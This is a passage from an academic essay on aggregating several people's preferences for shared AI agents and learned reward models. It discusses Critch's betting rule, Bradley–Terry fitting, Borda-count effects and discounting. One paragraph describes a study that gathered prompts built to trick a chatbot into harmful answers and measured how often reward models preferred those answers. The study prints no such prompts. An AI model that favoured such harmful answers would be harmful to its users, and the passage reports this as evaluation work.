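In a 2020 podcast interview with Filan, Critch replied that people don't have common priors, because their genes and cultures differ. He also doubted that they ever quite have common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy would cause distress without ever noticing that they mean different things by "distress". In his experience, talking for longer always uncovers some confusion or difference in information.

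This is a good reply to the charge that disagreement is irrational, but it also counts against applying the theorem. If most lasting disagreements rest on a misunderstanding, the agent may be settling bets that the principals would have called off if they had talked a little longer. Critch pointed out that people can also change their minds by thinking, without new observations. The agent would still hold them to their initial predictions.

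Private information makes the problem worse. If Bob has secretly seen that the cake is green, he can accept the bet and be certain of 30, while Alice expects 27 and gets nothing. In his original paper, Critch suggests that principals might trade information for influence, so Alice could accept a lower initial weight in return for what Bob knows. He also considers having each principal state their beliefs as a function of the other's, and looking for a pair of beliefs that is stable under both functions. But there may be several such pairs, and it isn't clear how to choose among them.

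### Reporting beliefs honestly

One reviewer of Desai and colleagues thought the shifting weights would discourage lying, because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. This is partly right, since Alice maximizes the expected logarithm of her odds against Bob by reporting her true probabilities, whatever he reports. But Alice wants cake, and the report that maximizes her expected log odds may not be the one that gets her the most cake.

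Suppose Bob honestly reports a 10% probability of red, while Alice believes it is 90% but reports 50%. With equal initial weights, a red cake makes the odds 5 to 1 in her favor, so she gets all of it. A green cake makes them only 9 to 5 against her, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, which is more than she would expect if she reported honestly. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get if they always shared.

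Bob can do the same. If each either tells the truth or reports 50%, their expected utilities by their real beliefs are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each principal does better by reporting 50% whatever the other does, so they end up with half a cake each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the bet disappears because both principals try to improve their side of it. The reviewer's argument is stronger when the agent makes a long series of decisions, since a small inaccuracy then makes a principal lose more and more weight.

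Eliaz and Spiegler (2007), in *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade*, ask when a mechanism can get two people to reveal their beliefs and bet as they should. In their model, the two bet on which of two actions one of them will take, because no court can verify the underlying state. That person could take the wrong action just to win the bet, so the stakes can't exceed what she would lose by taking it. If this loss is the same in both states, a sealed-bid auction with the proceeds split equally works, whatever distribution the beliefs come from. If she loses nothing by taking the wrong action in one of the states, no mechanism works.

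A shared agent has the same weakness if its principals can influence what it observes. If the cake were green, Alice would gain 30 by dyeing it red before the robot saw it. The robot can safely offer the bet only if the loser would give up at least that much by tampering.

If the agent is a person or company that must be paid to make an effort, disagreement can also distort the pay. *Optimal contracts when the players think differently* (2025) finds that when the principal is more optimistic than the agent, the best contract may not always pay more for better results.

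Principals may also be unable to state precise probabilities, as two of the reviewers warned. Suppose Alice can say only that the probability of red is between 60% and 90%, and Bob that it is between 10% and 40%. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight could end up anywhere from 1.5 to 9 times Bob's, and Critch's rule doesn't determine whether she gets half the cake or all of it.

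The bet is worth between 18 and 27 to each principal, so neither will affirm that half a cake is at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto\* condition therefore forbids an aggregator from affirming that sharing is at least as good as the bet, even though sharing has the higher total utility whatever the color, 40 against 30. Their weaker version, which applies only when everyone ranks the outcomes the same way, lets the aggregator prefer sharing.

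### Judging the cake bet

Even if Alice and Bob are honest and equally well informed, their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, since Alice wants the bet because she thinks the cake is probably red, and Bob wants it because he thinks the cake is probably green. The bet also fails the no-betting test. An observer who ranks policies by what is good for Alice and Bob therefore need not rank the bet above sharing.

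A stronger argument against the bet is that, whatever the true probability r of a red cake, the robot could have done better for at least one principal without hurting the other, as long as r is neither 0 nor 1. If r is between one third and two thirds, splitting the cake is at least as good for both and better for at least one. If r is 0.9, the bet gives Alice an expected utility of 27 and Bob 3. The robot could ignore the color and give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7, splitting it otherwise. Alice would still expect 27, and Bob would expect 6. The bet is therefore what Brunnermeier and colleagues call belief-neutral inefficient.

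Blume and colleagues prove that this is typical of markets. If two people disagree about the chance of a history that both consider possible, an allocation that gives both something and is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto-optimal under any single true probability function. They also show how the problem grows with the number of people. Suppose a town has N equal groups, each certain that a project will turn out in the one way that benefits it and harms everyone else. Everyone supports the project, although they all know it will benefit only one group in N. An agent with many principals could easily face choices like this.

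Another reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper doubted that people would accept such unequal results, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favors somebody else. The theorem can partly answer this, because it takes the principals' utility functions as given, and these can include a dislike of inequality. If giving one person the whole cake lowered Alice's and Bob's utilities by 8 units each, the bet would be worth 19 to each of them, and they would rather share. But someone who values fairness may also object to the procedure, because the bet gives Bob only a 10% chance of getting the cake if Alice is right, while a fair coin toss would give each an equal chance.

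The best case for the bet treats it as a contract. The robot can carry out what Alice and Bob decided without judging that the result is better for them, and Mongin himself distinguishes decisions from preferences. If the robot refused, they could make the same bet privately, each promising to hand over half a cake if they lost. The bet may also be what persuades them to cooperate. If each could get 22 by buying a separate robot, they wouldn't cooperate just to share the cake, which is worth 20 to each, but they would for the bet, which is worth 27 to each.

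This was Critch's reason for studying Pareto-optimal policies. He told Filan that nobody knows exactly how good each side's alternative to an agreement is, so leaving any improvement unused raises the risk that someone will walk away. If the parties are nations building powerful AI systems, he fears the alternative could be war. But Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that each side will do better than its alternative. In the earlier table, Alice's initial weight could be high enough to give her an expected 29 and Bob 18, and Bob would refuse if he could get 20 elsewhere.

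However, Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He described the theorem as partly "a negative result", because it exposes a conflict between cooperation and fairness. He thought the most likely harm was that people would agree to a policy that looked excellent by their own beliefs, then lose badly because some of those beliefs were wrong.

Filan answered that we already tolerate institutions that reward good predictors, such as the stock market. Critch replied that some people don't tolerate them, and mentioned Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the wealth of the top 1%. Filan also pointed out that an investor who knows nothing about individual companies can buy an index fund, which holds the whole market.

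Critch's agent similarly lets a principal who doubts its own forecasts decline to bet, provided it knows what the other principals predict. If it adopts the average of their predictions, weighted by their initial weights, its share of the total weight never changes, because every observation multiplies its weight and the total by the same factor. If Alice and Bob have this option and full disclosure beforehand, it seems reasonable to hold them to their bet. It is much less reasonable when the principals are governments. Like the trustees who invest for an heir, they would be staking the interests of people who never agreed to the bet, in this case their citizens.

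### When evidence about facts bears on values

Consent can't justify the rule if the candidates are hypotheses about what is valuable, because a hypothesis can't benefit from a bet. In that case, the agent should let its weights shift only if it believes in something like Critch's hidden coin, which ties each set of values to a set of factual beliefs.

We can state what this belief involves. Let B be the correct factual model and V the correct utility function, and suppose that the observations o depend on B but not directly on V. Then

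P(V | o) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B | o), summing over factual models.

Evidence changes P(B | o), but P(V | B) stays as it was before the agent observed anything. So the agent never learns from these observations that facts and values are linked; it can only apply a link it assumed at the start.

With Critch's coin, the link is as strong as possible, since Alice's values are certainly correct if her factual beliefs are. An agent could assume a weaker link, for example by giving a probability of 0.2 to the single coin and 0.8 to two independent coins, all of them fair. After a red cake, the weight on Alice's utility function is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. No amount of evidence for her factual beliefs can raise the weight above 0.6, which is below the two thirds needed to give her the whole cake, so the agent always splits it. Under Critch's coin, the same evidence would push the weight toward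 1.

A good forecasting record can justify giving someone's value judgments some extra weight when the same skill or care lies behind both. Suppose two doctors disagree about how an illness will develop and how much its symptoms bother the patient. If one doctor's forecasts keep coming true, she may well have listened to the patient more carefully, so her opinion about the symptoms deserves more weight. Her record is much weaker evidence that she is right about whether the patient's comfort matters more than a stranger's life.

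In other cases, the value depends partly on the facts. Observations of how donkeys respond to injury could reasonably change how much weight Riedener's man gives to relieving the donkey. If he already thinks that equal pains matter equally, he is only learning how much pain the donkey feels. Similarly, if the candidates are guesses about what one person wants, that person's choices are direct evidence about V, and the formula above no longer applies.

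The color of a cake has no such connection with who ought to eat it. If Alice and Bob swapped color forecasts but kept their values, a red cake would favor Bob's values instead, though nothing relevant to the merits of either view would have changed. The shift results from which beliefs happened to be paired with which values. An agent can avoid it by assigning a probability to every combination of factual model and utility function. An agent unsure which goal was worth reaching would then behave as the one on the frozen lake did only if it gave zero probability to two of the four combinations. It would have to be certain, before taking a step, that goal 2 was right if the ice was slippery and wrong if it wasn't.

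## Weighted sums in learned reward models

Developers who train language models on human preferences start with people's choices between pairs of responses, rather than a list of utility functions, and usually fit one scoring function to all of the choices. When people disagree, that function aggregates their preferences, and we can ask whether it does so as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

### Fitting a reward model

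In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the better one. A reward model is a function that learns from these choices to give every response a numerical score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual way of fitting one. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator picks response p over response q with probability

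1 / (1 + e^−(r(p) − r(q))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The developer chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, then trains the language model to produce responses with high expected scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The penalty conflicts with independence, one of the theorem's premises. Suppose two responses have the same score and the original model gives each half the time. Always giving the same response incurs a penalty, but continuing to give each half the time does not. The training objective therefore ranks the mixture above either response alone, which violates independence in the same way as Diamond's preference for a coin toss. Without the penalty, the objective is an expected utility with the reward model as its utility function. The remaining question is whether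 the reward model is a weighted sum of the annotators' utility functions.

### Averaging separate models

We could make a learned reward model a weighted sum by fitting a separate model to each annotator and averaging the results. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for considering only weighted sums. The paper assumes that each person's utility is linear in some fixed features of a response, so a person's reward model is a list of feature weights, and averaging the models means averaging the lists.

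The average of several reward models depends on the scale of each model, and Bradley–Terry fitting sets that scale by how consistently a person chooses. Suppose one annotator picks the first of two responses 90% of the time, and another picks the second 99% of the time. Their score gaps are 2.2 and 4.6, so the average favors the second response by 1.2. If the second annotator were tired and picked the second response only 80% of the time, their gap would be 1.4 and the average would favor the first response by 0.4, even though they may care just as much. If an annotator always picks the same response, no finite gap fits best, and the scale depends on the limit the developer puts on the scores.

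The developer could apply one of the normalization rules discussed earlier, but would still have to justify the choice. If annotators report their feature weights directly, they can also gain influence by exaggerating those weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine rules that remove this incentive. One counts only which option each person favors on each question, and another follows one person chosen at random, but neither compares how strongly different people feel.

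Any average with positive weights at least respects unanimity among the annotators' models. A single model fitted to everyone's choices may not.

### When the fitted model overrules everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a single linear reward model fitted to people whose preferences are also linear. We can see the problem in an example with two features, detail and accuracy, and three responses from the paper, A, B and C. Two thirds of the annotators value detail and accuracy equally, and the rest care only about brevity. All of them compare A, B and C, and the developer then uses the fitted model to score a new response, D.

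| Response | Detail, accuracy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1, 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the model ranks C higher. The two groups split two to one on every pair in the data, so the best gap for each pair on its own would be 0.69. The three gaps can't all be 0.69, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best fit is 0.94 for that gap and 0.47 for each of the others. Detail alone accounts for these gaps exactly, so the fitted model gives accuracy no weight.

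The fitted model is still a weighted sum of the two groups' utility functions, but its weights are 0 for the majority and −0.47 for the minority. Weak Pareto rules out this kind of aggregator. The argument from Farkas's lemma applies here, with differences in features in place of shifts of probability. If there is some change in features that everyone would like, a linear reward respects unanimity about all possible responses only if it is a weighted sum with no negative weights.

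D was not in the training data, but Ge and colleagues show that adding a unanimous comparison doesn't always help. They give each of the three original responses a near copy and place the copy of C a tiny step away, in a direction that both groups favor. Because the step is so small, the comparison between C and its copy adds almost the same amount to the fitting error whichever way the model ranks them. The model ranks the copy below C, even though both groups prefer the copy. Their theorem covers Bradley–Terry fitting and most other methods that minimize a convex measure of error.

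Ge and colleagues' remedy ranks responses from the top down. For each position, it considers only the responses that some linear reward could put there while respecting every unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. They prove that the unanimity requirement has to be explicit, because any linear rule based only on majority verdicts will sometimes violate a unanimous preference.

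Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the 2024 proof that can be corrected without changing the theorem. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry fitting respects unanimity about the responses in the data if each response can have its own independent score. The failure to respect unanimity comes from using one formula for all responses, which a developer must do to score new ones.

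A more flexible formula does not guarantee that a reward model will respect unanimous comparisons. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct counterexamples for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They explain that common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, influence the fit most, so the model can get a unanimous but minor comparison wrong.

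This suggests changing the data instead. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different preferences. Our example fails the first condition because every comparison varied detail and none varied accuracy alone. Even coverage is an idealization, though, and a model fitted with Bradley–Terry can still violate a unanimous preference if the lengths vary with direction.

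Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs in real data, using a dataset in which five people per question each ranked four statements written by a language model. A linear Bradley–Terry model fitted to 500 questions reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalizes such reversals directly, reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. Both models were tested on the rankings they were fitted to, so the figures don't measure how well either would do on new statements.

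### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers a given response to another one from the set. Even a model that can give every response its own score therefore doesn't add up people's utilities.

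At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals its actual average win rate. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses J, K, L, from best to worst, and 40% rank them K, L, J. J beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. K beats J 40% of the time and always beats L, so its average is 70%, the highest of the three. Without L, J beats K by 60% to 40%. L therefore determines whether J or K comes first, even though every annotator ranks it below K. A fixed weighted sum of utilities would rank J and K in the same order with or without L.

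The Borda count also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%, average utility rises by 3.2 units. But the fitted model scores mentioning the grants below leaving them out, because 80% of users prefer to have them left out.

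The Borda count ranks responses by average utility in some cases, for example when the differences between annotators act like random noise with the same spread for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

Our earlier example with x, y and z shows why this matters for Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose half the annotators have candidate 1's utilities, half have candidate 2's, and each always picks the response they like better. Every comparison splits evenly, so the fitted model gives all three responses the same score. It therefore ranks z equal to a coin toss between x and y, although everyone prefers z. If z were worth 4 to everyone instead of 6, the annotators would make the same choices but would all prefer the toss. No rule based only on those choices can match the unanimous preference in both cases. Ge and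 colleagues study unanimity about pairs of definite responses, but Harsanyi's theorem requires unanimity about lotteries, which annotators are not normally asked about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the score depends on something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. They tested this on a dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. One of their models did so for 32.1% when they used its average scores, but for only 13.4% when they used the low end of each range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%,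 compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement came from using the low end of each range, which makes the method closer to a worst-case rule than to a weighted sum.

More recent work has not overturned the Borda result. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also point out that if developers replace annotators' split votes with the majority's verdict before fitting, they get a different rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority. Both the Borda count and its policy consequences can change when the set of responses contains many near copies of one answer. A 2025 proposal addresses this by giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others.

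Other researchers try to learn more from each person. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. A developer could then maximize a weighted sum or any other function of people's utilities. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and instead looks for a policy whose responses at least half of annotators would prefer, on average, to those of any rival policy. It has a better worst-case guarantee about average utility than Bradley–Terry fitting, but it doesn't produce the complete ranking that Harsanyi's theorem is about.

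### Objectives with different discount rates

An agent that acts over many steps can have trouble adding objectives even when it knows each of them exactly. Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action, and multiplies rewards t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this format cannot in general represent the sum of two objectives with different discount factors.

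In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two objectives with equal weights, the plans have these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

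The best plan is to play once and then work. But an agent that applies equal weights again at the next step faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

To keep to its plan, the agent must multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one step, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works. The ratio of play's weight to work's falls from 1 to 0.56 after one step, 0.31 after two and about 0.003 after ten.

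The general argument starts from the fact that each objective's value is its reward now plus its discount factor times the value Vᵢ of what follows. Harsanyi's theorem makes the agent's value a weighted sum of the objectives' values. For that sum to have the same form, with one discount factor γ and fixed weights, we need

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ = γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

for every possible future. If V₁ and V₂ can vary separately and both weights are non-zero, this requires γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. Otherwise the reward must depend on how much time has passed, or more generally on the agent's history. Pitis's solution is to add one number per objective to the state, which keeps track of how its weight has changed.

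This resembles Critch's rule, except that the weights change with time rather than with evidence, so anyone can calculate the shift in advance. Viewed from the starting point, the agent still maximizes a sum with fixed weights. The problem doesn't arise if a reward model scores one complete response at a time.

But consistency gives the agent's starting preferences a lot of influence over its later choices. Pitis doubts that later generations should have to carry out their ancestors' plans, and suggests moving the weights partway back toward current preferences at each step. He tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's tastes shift over ten steps toward playing only occasionally. If the weights move back by 2% per step, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.198 by the original preferences, compared with a maximum of 3.200.

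### The case against using the theorem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for aligning AI with people's combined preferences. Besides rejecting its axioms, they argue that the preferences developers collect are often the wrong ones to add. Suppose users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure what they would enjoy, but whether the model should write the stories also depends on legal and moral considerations. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model that weights everyone equally will learn to overlook it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in the first case, and that the people most affected might get more weight in the second.

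They also doubt that people's utilities can be compared, or that each person has a complete ranking. They think the goal is impractical, because a single system that tried to maximize everyone's combined preferences would face the same problems of information and computation as a central planner. No company or government able to build it would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever built it would hold enormous power.

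The results above support part of this case. Harsanyi's theorem can't justify Bradley–Terry fitting, because the fitting can give people negative weights or replace their utilities with Borda counts.

The best reply uses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own distinction between the procedure a system follows and the standard by which we judge the results. Harsanyi's theorem concerns the standard. Someone who accepts a weighted sum of well-being as the standard can still favor vetoes, markets or many separate AI systems as the best way to raise that sum.

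Their alternative, in which the affected parties negotiate standards for each system, doesn't avoid weights either. If the parties agree on a Pareto-optimal policy and the system can randomize, that policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, so negotiation is a way of choosing the weights. Standards can also conflict, as preferences can. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, and their results imply that a fitted model may give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

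This reply assumes that each party has a utility function, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute. If preferences are incomplete, the theorem of Danan and colleagues still yields weighted sums, but it yields a set of them, which may not determine which of two policies to choose. The reply also does not justify counting everyone equally. Nor does it answer the political objection, because one can accept a weighted sum as the right standard and still agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that nobody should build a single powerful system to maximize it.
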